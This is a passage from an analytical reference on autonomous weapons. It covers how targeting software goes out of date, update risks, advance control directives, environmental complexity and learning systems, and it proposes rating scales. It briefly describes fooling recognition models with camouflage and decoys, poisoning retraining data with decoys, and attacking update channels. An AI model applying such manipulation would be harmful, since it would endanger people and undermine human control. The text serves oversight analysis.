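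Enemies can also change their camouflage, signals or tactics. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article by West, Keene and colleagues for the Australian Army's research centre, gives an example of each. In mid-2022, Russian forces adopted camouflage and decoys that confused the object recognition on small Ukrainian drones. A jammer with a fixed frequency band becomes useless once enemy drones move to another band. In an American exercise, Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes. The system did not recognise them as human because its training data contained nobody who moved like that.

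A model can also go out of date without any effort by the enemy. West and colleagues include changes in terrain and in friendly forces among the causes. If an army receives vehicles of a type the enemy also drives, its recognition software may now endanger its crews.

Some of these errors are much harder to notice than others. Defenders soon learn that they missed a drone when it hits something. A weapon that starts attacking the wrong kind of truck far behind enemy lines could continue for weeks, especially if nobody examines its recordings. West and colleagues report that in most cases the Australian forces' robotic systems neither store their data in accessible formats nor feed it into retraining.

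### The chance that something important has changed

Suppose that important changes arrive at random, on average once every 30 days. Divide a period of *T* days into *n* very short slices. Each slice has a chance of *T*/(30*n*) of containing a change, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − *T*/(30*n*))^*n*. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−*T*/30), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one change is therefore:

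1 − e^(−*T*/30)

The middle column of the table gives the results. The other two columns replace 30 with 7 for a faster war and with 90 for a slower one.

| Days since the update | One change every 7 days on average | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| 7 | 63% | 21% | 7% |
| 30 | 99% | 63% | 28% |
| 90 | over 99% | 95% | 63% |

If changes occur at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that at least one has occurred passes one half after about 21 days and reaches 63 per cent after 30 days. It is still below 100 per cent then because changes sometimes come close together, leaving other 30-day periods with none.

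These figures apply to the end of an update cycle, when the software is oldest. Over a whole 30-day cycle, the system would spend on average about 37 per cent of its time with at least one important change missing from its software. Weekly updates would reduce this to 11 per cent, and updates every 90 days would raise it to 68 per cent.

An update also reflects only the data used to make it. If engineers need three days to collect images, retrain the model and test it, the software is already three days out of date when it arrives, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has missed something. More frequent updates cannot remove this delay.

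The calculation assumes that changes come at a constant average rate, that one change does not make another more likely, and that each update accounts for all earlier changes. It also treats every important change as equally serious. The 30-day figure is only an example.

The assumption of a constant rate fails when an enemy adapts because the system is in use. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukrainian interceptor drones had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May of that year, and that Russian activity then declined. But Russia was preparing jet-powered models, and launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July. They write that Russia changes its drones and tactics as soon as Ukraine scales up its defences against one type of threat. A successful weapon may therefore go out of date faster than an unsuccessful one, and a small trial that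 the enemy did not notice would make the software look more durable than it is.

An enemy may also save a new decoy for the first day of an offensive, or introduce it just after a scheduled update. Other changes are abrupt and affect many systems at once. On 1 February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from its Starlink satellite network. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's quest to intensify the theater wide battlefield air interdiction campaign* that this was already weakening Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at long range.

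Identical machines go out of date together. With weekly updates and a 30-day average, 21 per cent is the chance that all 10,000 drones from the warehouse have the same gap in their software, not the share of drones that have one. Losses from outdated software may therefore be rare but very large, and buying more of the same drone does not protect against them.

### How fast the war in Ukraine changes

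Russia's jet drones are the best-documented recent case of a defence going out of date and recovering. Ukraine intercepted 50 to 60 per cent of them in the summer of 2026, 66 per cent in October and 77 per cent in the last week of November (Muchitsch, 2026, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*). In that November week, 255 of 1,126 got through. Ukraine stopped 91 per cent of Russia's other drones in the same week (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). On 6 December the Ukrainian commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said the rate for jet drones had reached at least 80 per cent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

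Recovery thus took about five months and was still incomplete. The numbers come from one of the warring sides and measure a whole defence, including its pilots. Drapatyi credited F-16 fighters with 40 per cent of the jet drones shot down. The numbers cannot show how much of the drop came from outdated software or how much of the recovery came from new software.

Drone software can change within weeks. *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences (KKrVA), examines one Russian group whose software was updated every month or even every two weeks. The group apparently received continuous reports from the front and knew which version worked best in which area. The paper identifies at least 25 different builds on the Russian side, about four of which received regular updates during 2025.

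Communications and navigation have also kept changing. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* that Russian drones would get 20-element antennas in September 2026 to resist jamming. Many of the newer Russian weapons navigate on their own, so Ukraine has to jam their satellite navigation instead of a link to an operator. According to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Russia had added an additional autonomous navigation system to its jet-powered Geran-4 by October. Ukraine was approving two or three new drone models a day, though Kryzhanivska notes that not all of them were innovative.

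*Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026) describes development cycles that have shrunk from years to weeks or even days. At a forum in Kyiv in September, Maria Berlinska, who heads a Ukrainian drone project, said that technology at the front can now change within several months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Both estimates can be right if they count different things, with a new software build taking weeks and a new class of weapon taking months. Thirty days is therefore a plausible guess for the average time between important changes to a system at the front, but nobody appears to have measured it.

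The attackers may be collecting data too. Russia sent dozens of jet drones on daytime raids in late 2026, even though they work better at night. Analysts cited in the December issue of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) think Russia did this to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If they are right, even raids that a defence defeats can help make it outdated.

### How long military updates take

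West and colleagues want armies to update robotic systems within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation, or take 72 hours at most to produce, check and deliver an update. They consider updates during a fight unrealistic with current technology and aim for updates between engagements. Ukrainian soldiers came close to this in 2022. They sent pictures of new Russian camouflage to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model, and a patch reached the drones within days.

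Australia's forces are far from that target. Updates usually have to go through the original manufacturer or the procurement system, and a unit that finds a fault in a model typically cannot correct it without several stages of certification. The forces have no uniformed specialists to retrain models and no team assigned to modify robots during an operation. West and colleagues propose a deployable unit to do this work, which could issue updates daily, much as armies change their cryptographic keys. Australia's Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Unit is a good precedent, since it already sends aircraft new data files as threats change.

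*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), an August white paper for the Munich research institute fortiss, traces the delay to the way armed forces buy equipment. It describes a "lifecycle paradox" in which large platforms are supposed to last for decades and their electronics for years, while software needs to change within days or weeks, and AI models within hours. A system certified in 2025 may have to run models trained on data from 2040, and repeating the whole certification for each new model would be impractical.

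The mismatch is real, but the figure of hours is only what the researchers think defence needs. The Russian group, working in wartime with little bureaucracy, managed two weeks to a month. Dillon and colleagues go further than fortiss and expect daily or even hourly updates, but their employer has a commercial interest in the work. They are more convincing about the difficulty of delivering updates. An army might have to update tens of thousands of machines at once, which they compare to football fans all trying to use their phones in the same stadium, possibly while an enemy jams the network.

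### Rating the update interval

The following scale, another proposal of this reference, uses calendar time. Each limit is about three or four times the one before.

| Rating | Longest time between human revisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A week | The learning drone, if technicians revise its software after each day's flying |
| 1 | A month | Phalanx, if technicians revise it between patrols of a few weeks |
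| 2 | Three months | A patrol boat that gets new software once a season |
| 3 | A year | An undersea vehicle that spends half a year under the ice |
| 4 | More than a year, or no revision at all | A Harpy with a two-year-old radar list; a landmine |

The rater should use the longest interval between updates that the operating plan allows, since an average would hide the stored drones that go longest without one. An update counts only once it is installed on the machine. Changes that a system makes to itself are not updates and belong in the rating for learning.

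Anyone with access to the maintenance log can check when a system's software was last corrected. A scale that measured the chance that something has changed since then would be closer to what a commander wants to know, but it would depend on a guess about the enemy. The commander therefore has to consider the rating alongside an estimate of how fast the surroundings are changing. A system rated 1 may well be out of date at the front in Ukraine, while a survey vehicle rated 3 may be fine in a quiet ocean.

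### The risks of frequent updates

Opponents of rapid updates point out that every revision can introduce new faults. Suppose the engineers of the toy air-defence gun retrain it to treat fast objects as possible drones. It now fires at jet drones, and perhaps also at a business jet that the old model would have ignored. The engineers would discover this before release only if their tests included business jets.

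A second illustrative calculation assumes that each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault. Daily updates then give a 26 per cent chance of at least one faulty update in 30 days, four weekly updates give about 4 per cent, and a single monthly update gives 1 per cent. But if important changes come every 30 days on average, the system would be missing a change for about 2 per cent of the time under daily updates, 11 per cent under weekly ones and 37 per cent under monthly ones. On these numbers, weekly updates look like a fair compromise, but much depends on how quickly people notice a fault and whether they can restore the previous version.

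West and colleagues admire the Ukrainian camouflage patch but warn that soldiers who get improvised updates directly from local engineers can bypass quality checks. Units may also end up with incompatible versions of the software.

An enemy can also attack a system through its update channel. A typical set of defence software can contain thousands of components from many suppliers, according to Sofia and colleagues, who regard the open-source parts, the outside AI frameworks and the update distribution system as a critical target. Someone who took control of the distribution system could alter every machine that accepts updates from it. The enemy may not even need to break in, because it can place decoys where they will appear in battlefield images. If analysts label the decoys as real vehicles, the next model will learn from the mistake, and a 24-hour deadline gives them little time to notice.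 Refusing all updates is no safer, because people also find security holes after delivery and need updates to close them.

The objection that software will be updated faster than it can be tested is the hardest to answer. Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, in which engineers who change one module re-examine only the safety arguments that depend on it. This suits ordinary software with clear boundaries between modules, but it suits a learned model less well, because retraining the model on new camouflage adjusts parameters that also affect how it classifies everything else. Even if engineers changed only that module, they would have to repeat most of its tests.

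West and colleagues would let authorised units make changes within limits that people have approved beforehand, after testing them in a simulation. This is reasonable for a map or a radio setting, but they also suggest making the detection of adversaries more sensitive during periods of higher risk. That change may involve a single number, yet it could bring many more people under suspicion and, on an armed system, get some of them killed. Pre-approved limits should therefore reflect how a change could affect the choice of targets, even if the change to the code is small.

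Armed forces could also release updates that restrict what a system may attack faster than updates that expand it. An update that takes a radar off a target list or adds a no-fire zone could go out within hours, while one that adds a new kind of target would wait for full testing. This rule, like one-way walls between functions, works less well for a ship's defences.

### Authorising machine action in advance

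When nobody can reach a machine during its work, people have to make their decisions before it leaves. *Meaningful Human Command*, by the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt, proposes that they do so in an advance control directive, a document in which a commander authorises what the machine may do while no person can intervene.

Devitt is concerned about software that answers a cyberattack too fast for a person to follow, and about vessels that cross the deep ocean at a few knots, so slowly that nobody watching stays alert. In both cases a human supervisor may have formal control but little grasp of events. Devitt proposes rehearsing the mission in simulation, slowing the fast system down and speeding the slow one up until people can think through each decision. A team that includes the commander, lawyers and engineers then agrees on a directive that sets out the permitted actions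 and the conditions that trigger them. During the mission, the machine compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the matching action and keeps a record for the commander.

A directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may perform, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. Devitt argues only that any justified use of autonomous weapons ought to have such a document, not that their use is justified.

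The model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Doctors have used these directives since the 1970s, but Devitt reports extensive evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways that nobody discussed. But Devitt argues that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind.

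This reply only partly resolves the difficulty. Restricting the machine does not restrict the enemy's behaviour, which is the part most likely to differ from the plan. In a hospital, a relative or doctor reads the directive at the bedside and may realise that it does not fit the case, whereas the machine has only its sensors and its model. The commander also authorises risks to other people, while a patient mainly accepts risks to themselves.

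A directive cannot make up for outdated software. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on mobile missile launchers north of a river, but the enemy has since disguised its launchers as fuel trucks and engineers have not updated the recognition software. The directive may still be sound, but the weapon may apply it to the wrong vehicles. Directives also go out of date. Devitt expects armed forces to build up a library of directives and revise them systematically. This would save work, but it could encourage officers to sign last year's document with a new date, the kind of box-ticking Devitt warns against.

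None of this makes advance authorisation illegitimate. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that armed forces can permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets without human input or oversight at the time. *Autonomous control is human control* (2018), a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise holds that control need not always mean direct intervention, but notes that attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack if circumstances change. Relying on an autonomous weapon may sometimes satisfy that duty, but other situations may require substantial direct human involvement.

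One practical way to test a directive against that duty is to list the changes that would lead its writers to call off the attack, then check whether the machine can detect each one. For a torpedo sent against a warship in empty water, the list may be short and the sensors adequate. If the list includes an attempt by the crew to surrender and the torpedo cannot detect that, the directive does not cover the case, and either a person needs to stay in contact with the torpedo or the attack should not go ahead.

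Devitt's list of what a directive should contain includes no expiry date, and a directive should have one for each measure of elapsed time. It might permit attacks only during the first 48 hours of a mission, within six hours of the last contact and within 14 days of the last tested update. The right limits would depend on the pace of change. The response to expiry needs equal care because, as Sofia and colleagues observe, inaction can be a failure in defence. A ship's gun that shut down 14 days after its last update would leave the crew exposed, so it should switch to a mode in which a person approves each shot. An undersea vehicle has no crew to approve shots, but it can lock its weapons and continue its survey.

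## Environmental complexity: whether the relevant variables can be fixed in advance

The environment rating measures how hard it is to list every tactically relevant variable before deployment. Even recently revised software can lack one that nobody thought of. The difficulty depends on the task as well as the place. A drone that only maps a city needs data on walls, wires and weather. A drone that attacks people in the same streets would also have to distinguish a man running to attack from one running away.

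### Terrain, computation and uncertainty

Rough ground does not raise the rating, because the designers of a robot that crosses boulder fields can specify beforehand that slope, grip and the size of the gaps matter. NIST does count mechanical constraints towards environmental complexity, but the same ground can be hard for one vehicle and easy for another. A large vehicle crosses a ditch more easily than a small one but has more trouble with a narrow bridge. Mobility matters to someone buying vehicles, but being able to move easily through a market does not make an armed robot better at judging the people in it.

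Environmental complexity is also separate from the amount of computation a task requires. Chess has far more possible games than any computer could play through, but the board and a short record of earlier moves contain everything that should affect the next move. SIPRI cites Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that computers could match adults at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. How hard a task seems to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to program.

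The rating also does not cover uncertainty about the value of a known variable. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* gives the example of a driverless car that has no information on whether the road ahead is slippery but has to keep driving. Its designers know that grip matters, so they can write a rule for when the car cannot measure it, such as slowing down, but they cannot write such a rule for a variable missing from their list.

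### Heyns on open environments

Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, defined "autonomous" partly by environment in a 2013 report to the United Nations. He distinguished automatic systems, such as household appliances, which operate in structured and predictable surroundings, from autonomous systems, which can function in open environments where circumstances are unstructured and keep changing. He concluded that an autonomous system's actions may ultimately be unpredictable, especially in armed conflict and even more so when it encounters other autonomous systems.

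This link is useful, but it concerns what a machine can cope with, while the environment rating concerns what the machine will face. These can differ greatly, because an army can put a very simple weapon in a very complicated place.

Alwardt and Krüger (2016), in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, turned Heyns's idea into a four-step scale: a fixed perimeter on the battlefield, mobile operation on the battlefield, a contested environment, and a civil environment. They rated the anti-personnel mine and close-in guns such as Phalanx 1. They rated a cruise missile and the Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, from 2 to 4 depending on the mission.

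These were only rough estimates, as they said, but the mine's score shows a weakness in the scale, whose lower steps reflect whether the weapon moves. A mine buried in a farm track never moves, yet soldiers, children and cattle may all walk over it. Alwardt and Krüger separately warn about simple systems that act on their own in complex civilian surroundings, and this mine fits that description.

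At the upper end of NIST's scale, which is closer to the designer's problem, only a small share of the possible courses of action would work, and there is little margin for error. But nobody can calculate that share without first knowing all the possible courses of action.

### Six sources of difficulty

SIPRI separates the complexity of a task from that of its environment. A task is hard to program if its specification is vague, if nobody can measure success, if it involves many steps and options, or if it requires interaction with people or other machines. An environment is hard to model if sensors can observe only part of it, if people do not know it well, or if it is unstructured, cluttered, changing or hostile. It is also harder if the same action does not always have the same effect. For someone trying to write a list of relevant variables, these factors reduce to six:

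- **Number.** A cluttered or unfamiliar place contains more kinds of thing that might matter.
- **Observability.** A variable is of little use to a machine whose sensors cannot detect it. A camera can show that a man is running, but the reason may not be visible at all.
- **Interaction.** Some variables, such as whether a man is carrying a rifle, mean little without others.
- **Speed of change.** Values can change in seconds, and the list itself can change too, as when jet engines made low speed a poor sign of a hostile drone.
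- **Manipulation.** An enemy can fake a signal or hide it. SIPRI reports an experiment in which changes to a picture, too small for people to see, made software label a lion as a library.
- **Judgement.** The law sometimes requires a decision that no measurement settles, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

The following comparison is a judgement about typical cases. It assumes that the targets are warships at sea, missiles and aircraft in air defence, and soldiers and vehicles on land.

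| Source of difficulty | Open sea | Air defence | Trench line | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Small | Small for missiles, larger near air routes | Moderate | Very large, and different from street to street |
| Observability | Good for hulls and engines, poor for a crew's intentions | Good for speed and heading, poor for who is on board | Poor in smoke and under cover | Poor, because walls and crowds hide much of it |
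| Interaction | Weak | Moderate, since a flight path means more beside a timetable | Strong for people | Strong for almost everything |
| Speed of change | Hours | Seconds | Minutes in an assault, days otherwise | Minutes, as when a school closes for the day |
| Manipulation | False identification signals | Decoys | Camouflage and decoys | All of these, plus fighters dressed as civilians |
| Judgement | Occasional: hospital ships, shipwrecked crews, surrender | Rare for missiles, frequent for crewed aircraft | Frequent: the wounded and those who surrender | Constant |

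Air defence shows that speed and environmental complexity are separate. A gun facing missiles has only seconds to fire, but few variables matter and its radar can measure them. If the same gun is near an airport, it has no more time to fire, but more variables matter.

Civilian robots follow a similar pattern. In 2016, SIPRI found that self-driving technology was well understood for factory floors, airport tarmac and motorways, but that vehicles were much harder to build for city centres, where no programmer could account for every combination of events. Driverless cars have improved greatly since, but SIPRI's explanation still holds. Any model of the world is a simplification, so a system may always meet a "corner case", a situation that its model does not represent. Cars can often respond by stopping and waiting, but this may be too late for a weapon that has already fired.

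### From 1,024 situations to a million

Suppose that every variable has only two values, yes or no. Each added variable then doubles the number of possible situations, so *n* variables give 2^*n* situations. Ten variables give 1,024 situations and twenty give 1,048,576. If engineers tested one situation a minute without a break, they would need about 17 hours to cover ten variables, about two years to cover twenty, and about 2,000 years to cover thirty.

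Designers do not need to test every situation. Some combinations cannot occur, and simple rules can settle many others. If the gun must hold fire whenever an object is moving away, that one rule settles half of the 1,048,576 situations. If ten of the twenty variables can each rule out firing on their own, only 1,024 situations remain to be decided. Engineers would still have to check that each rule works, but that would take far fewer tests.

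If twenty yes-or-no variables fall into two groups of ten that do not affect each other, engineers can also test each group separately, which takes 2,048 tests in total. They can also cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. This takes only eight well-chosen tests, although they may miss an error that occurs only when three variables take particular values. How the variables interact therefore matters more than how many there are, because it determines which of these shortcuts are safe.

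An omitted variable is worse than an untested combination. With an untested combination, the software still receives all the relevant information, so a sound general rule may well produce the right action. Engineers also know which combinations they skipped and can test them later.

Suppose the list leaves out a twenty-first variable, whether the person in view is surrendering. Each of the 1,048,576 situations is then two situations, one with a surrender and one without. The software receives the same data in both, so it does the same thing in both. Where the right actions differ, it will act wrongly in at least one, however good its rule is. Engineers could test all 1,048,576 combinations, record a perfect score, and still not notice the omission, because their tests vary only the listed variables.

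Planning software and machine learning reduce the number of situations that people have to anticipate, but people must still decide what matters. SIPRI describes control software that weighs the likely consequences of its possible actions and can therefore handle situations its designers did not foresee. If the software's goals give no weight to a school beside the road, though, an attack next to the school will score as well as one in an empty field. Engineers use machine learning where an environment is too complicated to model by hand. A trained model can pick up features that nobody listed, but if the labels on its training images did not distinguish surrendering soldiers from fighting ones, nothing in the training pushed it to separate them.

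### A formal test of relevance

Astrid Rakow's *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* offers a precise way to decide which variables are relevant. The basic idea is that a variable is relevant if the system performs worse without it.

Engineers start with a model of the environment and a ranked list of the system's goals. The method treats the mission as a game between the system and its environment, and works out how well the system could do if it observed everything accurately. It then removes observations or built-in knowledge and checks whether the system could still do as well. A set of information is "weakly relevant" if it is enough for the best result and removing anything from it would make it insufficient. It is "relevant" if, in addition, no other set of observations would be enough given the same built-in knowledge.

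Rakow gives the example of a vehicle that must calculate its average acceleration. It can measure its position, its speed and the time, but rain makes the position readings unreliable. Speed and time are then the only set of variables that qualifies, because position and time fail when it rains and all three together include one that is unnecessary. If the engineers can build in the knowledge that it will not rain, position and time work equally well.

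The example shows that knowledge can replace a sensor. Which variables are relevant also depends on the goal. A car approaching a pedestrian crossing must slow down for people who want to cross, whatever their exact number or the colour of their shirts. But if the car is also supposed to save time, the number matters, because a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker.

The system's picture of the world does not even have to be accurate. In another of Rakow's examples, a car's sensor always swaps two colours, but the car still makes the right choices because it can tell the two cases apart. By contrast, software that cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one lacks a distinction it needs to make the right choice.

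The method's main weakness is that it takes the model of the world as given, and Rakow leaves robustness against the unknown to future work. The method can therefore rule out variables in the model but cannot add any that the model lacks. If engineers applied it to a ship's gun using a model of the sky that contained missiles but no airliners, it would classify the signal that identifies a civilian aircraft as irrelevant. That result would be correct for the model but could be disastrous near an air route.

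### Miller's argument from chess and proxies

The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that for decisions to kill, no list of measurable variables will do. The argument has five steps:

1. The use of lethal force is always subject to moral principles. In war the main ones are military necessity, proportionality, and discrimination between combatants and civilians.
2. Applying these principles takes moral judgement, because they lack the precise content and fixed setting of the rules of a game.
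3. Machines cannot recognise moral properties such as innocence. At best, people can program them to follow measurable proxies.
4. Moral properties cannot be reduced to physical ones, so in all likelihood no dependable correlation exists between them and any proxies.
5. Weapons should therefore remain under the control of people who can understand moral principles and answer for what they do.

Miller supports the second step by comparing war with chess. Chess has one fixed board that both players know, pieces that cannot reproduce, exact rules, and a finite set of possible moves. War has none of these. Even the principles of war shift, since whether a risk to civilians is proportionate depends partly on the moral stakes of winning the battle. Miller adds that people have to keep reinterpreting these principles as weapons and settings change.

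DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's research agency, used the same comparison when it launched a programme on AI in unfamiliar situations. Ted Senator, who managed the programme, asked how an AI system would know if the chessboard had grown, or if the aim were now to capture all the opponent's pawns. The system would have to recognise that the world had changed, work out how, adapt its response and update its model, according to Space War's *Teaching AI systems to adapt to dynamic environments* (2019). Senator also doubted that the method behind self-driving cars would transfer to war. Those cars had learned from tens of millions of miles on roads with known rules, and collecting similar data for vehicles that travel off-road in hostile territory would be impractical.

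Machines have since become much better at handling unfamiliar situations. This weakens the chess comparison as a claim about tactics, but it weakens Miller's moral point less. A machine might work out by itself that the enemy is now using fuel trucks as missile launchers, which raises the question of who checks the discovery. But it could not work out in the same way how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify.

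For the third step, Miller imagines a weapon that fires only at armed two-legged figures in light blue uniforms with no other two-legged figures close by. Even "light blue" is a proxy, a band of infrared light. If the weapon killed fewer innocent people after an improvement, it would have become better at following its proxies, not at recognising innocence. Miller also cites Israel's war in Gaza, where software for selecting targets seemed to apply a crude numerical version of proportionality that put tens of civilians at risk for each militant. A person chose that number, and the software would apply it wherever it ran.

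The fourth step is the weakest, because a property can be irreducible and still have reliable signs. A debt is not the same thing as ink on paper, but a bank that relies on signed contracts will be right about nearly all its debts. Similarly, "a lawful target" does not mean "an object flying at a warship at three times the speed of sound", but over open water in wartime almost every such object is a lawful target. Miller is probably right that no proxy works everywhere, but a weapon does not need one that does.

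Soldiers also rely on uniforms, weapons and movement. Heyns noted that supporters of such weapons argue they should be compared with human conduct, which is not always a very high standard, and he accepted that robots would typically not kill out of panic or revenge. But he also pointed out that war often calls for common sense and an understanding of people's intentions. A soldier who sees a man in enemy uniform carrying a child out of a burning house can realise that the uniform is a poor guide here, even if training never covered such a case.

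### Can limits make the list short enough?

If no proxy works everywhere, people can restrict where and against what the weapon operates. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) write that older air defences raised relatively few objections because the guns stay in one place, their users are beside them and can see conditions change, and the targets are simple objects in the sky. They want users of any autonomous weapon to know whether civilians are present and to be able to limit how long it operates, over what area, and against which types of target.

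Miller partly agrees, accepting that even a weapon that learns might be under acceptable control if it does not learn during the mission, has a short range and a small explosive charge, and operates along trenches that civilians left long ago. Miller also requires that the stakes be very high, and would still prohibit any weapon that people cannot override.

The limits let designers leave out variables, just as knowing that it will not rain does. If no ferries or school buses can be in the area, the designers can leave out the variables that identify them. If the only permitted targets are missiles, they can leave out those that distinguish a soldier from a policeman. Each variable held constant halves the number of possible situations, so holding ten of twenty constant reduces the number from 1,048,576 to 1,024. As with an advance control directive, people make the moral judgement before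 launch. The real disagreement with Miller is over whether that judgement can replace one made at the moment of attack, which depends on what can happen between launch and attack.

Civilians may still enter an area after an order has declared it clear. A family may come back to feed its animals, or an ambulance may take a short cut. Because the designers relied on the area being empty, the weapon may have no means of detecting that people have entered. It is then in the same position as Rakow's vehicle, which is still navigating by position after it has started to rain.

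A short operation reduces this risk. If there were a 1 per cent chance in each hour that a civilian entered unnoticed, and the hours were independent, the chance of at least one such entry would be about 6 per cent over six hours, 38 per cent over two days and 97 per cent over two weeks. The risk is also lower if people can watch the area and suspend the attack, which is easier for a gun crew on site than for the operators of a drone that has flown out of radio range.

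The weapon could instead check for itself that the limit holds, and this check can be much cruder than assessing the variable that the limit was supposed to remove. A weapon meant for tanks does not need to tell civilians from soldiers if it holds fire whenever it detects anyone on foot within, say, 200 metres of the target. It would miss some chances to attack, and an enemy could exploit the rule by keeping people near its tanks. The crude check is useless for a weapon whose targets are people on foot.

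Removing civilians from the area does not by itself fix all the relevant variables. Miller points out that a machine defending against a mass attack by crewed fighter aircraft, in a theatre known to contain no civilians, could still mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's.

The law of war forbids attacks on people who have clearly shown that they intend to surrender and on people left defenceless by wounds. Confining a system to a smaller area or one without civilians does not remove the need to recognise these people, because they were lawful targets a moment earlier. Kayser and Pletsch describe legal status as fluid because it depends on context and on what a person does.

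Designers can put surrender on the list of variables, but it is difficult to measure. Raised hands are the obvious proxy, but a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them, and a soldier climbing out of a trench may raise them for another reason. Someone in a dugout may not know that a weapon is overhead, let alone which gesture its sensors can detect. If the weapon holds fire whenever it detects raised hands, some attackers will raise theirs and keep advancing. An army might accept this, but the rule would still fail to protect people who surrender in any other way.

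A shorter operation makes surrender less likely but no easier to recognise. Only limiting the type of target removes the problem. Missiles and uncrewed drones cannot surrender, so a weapon that attacks nothing else does not need to recognise surrender. A tank is an intermediate case, because its crew may climb out with their hands up while the tank remains a lawful target. Kayser and Pletsch would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, mainly on grounds of human dignity, and the difficulty of recognising surrender also supports this rule.

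The case for limits is therefore strong for defence against missiles and drones, and reasonable for weapons that target military equipment in an empty area that people are watching. It fails for weapons that target soldiers, even in a trench line with no civilians for miles.

### Rating the environment

The following scale is a proposal based on how complete the list is and whether the system can measure what is on it.

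| Rating | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People can list every relevant variable, and the sensors measure them all. | An unarmed undersea vehicle surveying mapped, empty water |
| 1 | The list is complete except for rare cases that people can name and the system can recognise. | Phalanx facing missiles on the open sea |
| 2 | The list is sufficient only while certain limits hold, and someone or something checks that they do. | Harpy over a desert that people have confirmed is empty and keep under watch |
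| 3 | People can name the variables, but the sensors cannot reliably measure some important ones. | A weapon that attacks soldiers along a trench line; a landmine in a farm track |
| 4 | People cannot list the variables in advance. | A weapon that attacks people in a city; the learning drone over inhabited ground |

The rating applies to a system doing a particular task in a particular place. Harpy's rating would rise from 2 to 3 over a busy port, because it cannot detect dock workers standing next to the radar. Conditions can also change during one operation, and NIST left open whether to rate normal conditions or the conditions at each moment. For a weapon, it is safer to rate the most complex place it could reach before anyone can stop it. A drone launched over empty fields with enough fuel to reach the next town should get the town's rating, unless a boundary keeps it out.

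A limit should count only if something enforces it. Kayser and Pletsch report that some existing weapons require the user to set limits for each mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. Setting limits for each mission takes longer, but it gives the user a reason to check whether the area is still empty of civilians. If nobody has checked since last month, the rater should ignore the limit and rate the environment as if civilians were there.

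## Learning: when a system adds variables nobody has checked

The learning rating depends on whether, between human revisions, a system can start acting on a variable that nobody has checked. A system that learns can sometimes add a relevant variable that its designers left out, but it can also add a false one. Engineers cannot test a learned variable before launch because the system has not learned it yet.

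### Five drones

Imagine five drones that search for mobile missile launchers. They carry the same camera and look identical on the runway.

1. The first follows rules that engineers wrote. It reports any vehicle that is over ten metres long, has at least four axles and carries a tube on its back.
2. The second uses a frozen model. Engineers trained it on thousands of labelled images without telling it which features to use, so it found its own.
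3. The third re-weights known variables in use. It starts with length, axle count and engine heat, and gives heat more weight after several cold nights on which hot engines belonged to launchers.
4. The fourth forms new variables in use. Its neural network keeps training in flight, and after some dozens of sightings part of the network responds to an object beside the vehicles that no engineer had in mind.
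5. The fifth is an agent, a program that plans and acts in steps, built on a frozen language model. It writes notes to a file and reads them before each decision. One note states that launchers in this sector park next to generator trucks.

Only the fourth and fifth drones add a variable while in use. The second may well rely on a feature that nobody has checked, but it has done so since it left the factory. If it makes a strange mistake, engineers can reproduce the mistake by testing the same model on a bench. The fourth drone may have changed again by the time it lands, so its mistakes may be harder to reproduce.

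The fifth is easy to miss because everything the drone has learned is in the notes, so an inspector who compares its parameters with the approved copy will find them identical. Not every stored entry is a new variable. A record that a grey lorry stood at a crossroads at noon is only data about that lorry. The note about generator trucks works as a rule because it changes how the drone will treat vehicles it has never seen.

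Re-weighting can in effect add a variable. If engineers included a variable but set its weight to zero, it has no effect until learning changes the weight, and their tests may never have covered it. The same problem arises when learning moves a weight outside the range they tested.

Re-weighting can be quite safe within a tested range. Suppose the toy ship's gun may move *a*, the weight for speed, between 0.5 and 0.7, and *b*, the weight for heading, between 0.3 and 0.5. It fires at any score above 6. Neither measurement can be negative, so an object's score is lowest when both weights are at their minimum and highest when both are at their maximum. An object with a speed of 4 and a heading value of 6 will always score between 3.8 and 5.8, so the gun can never learn to fire at it. An object with values of 8 and 9 will always score between 6.7 and 10.1, so the gun will always fire. Two calculations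 per object cover everything the gun could learn, and people can examine the objects whose scores might fall on either side of 6. This method doesn't work for a large neural network, because its output does not necessarily rise steadily as a parameter rises.

### The generator truck

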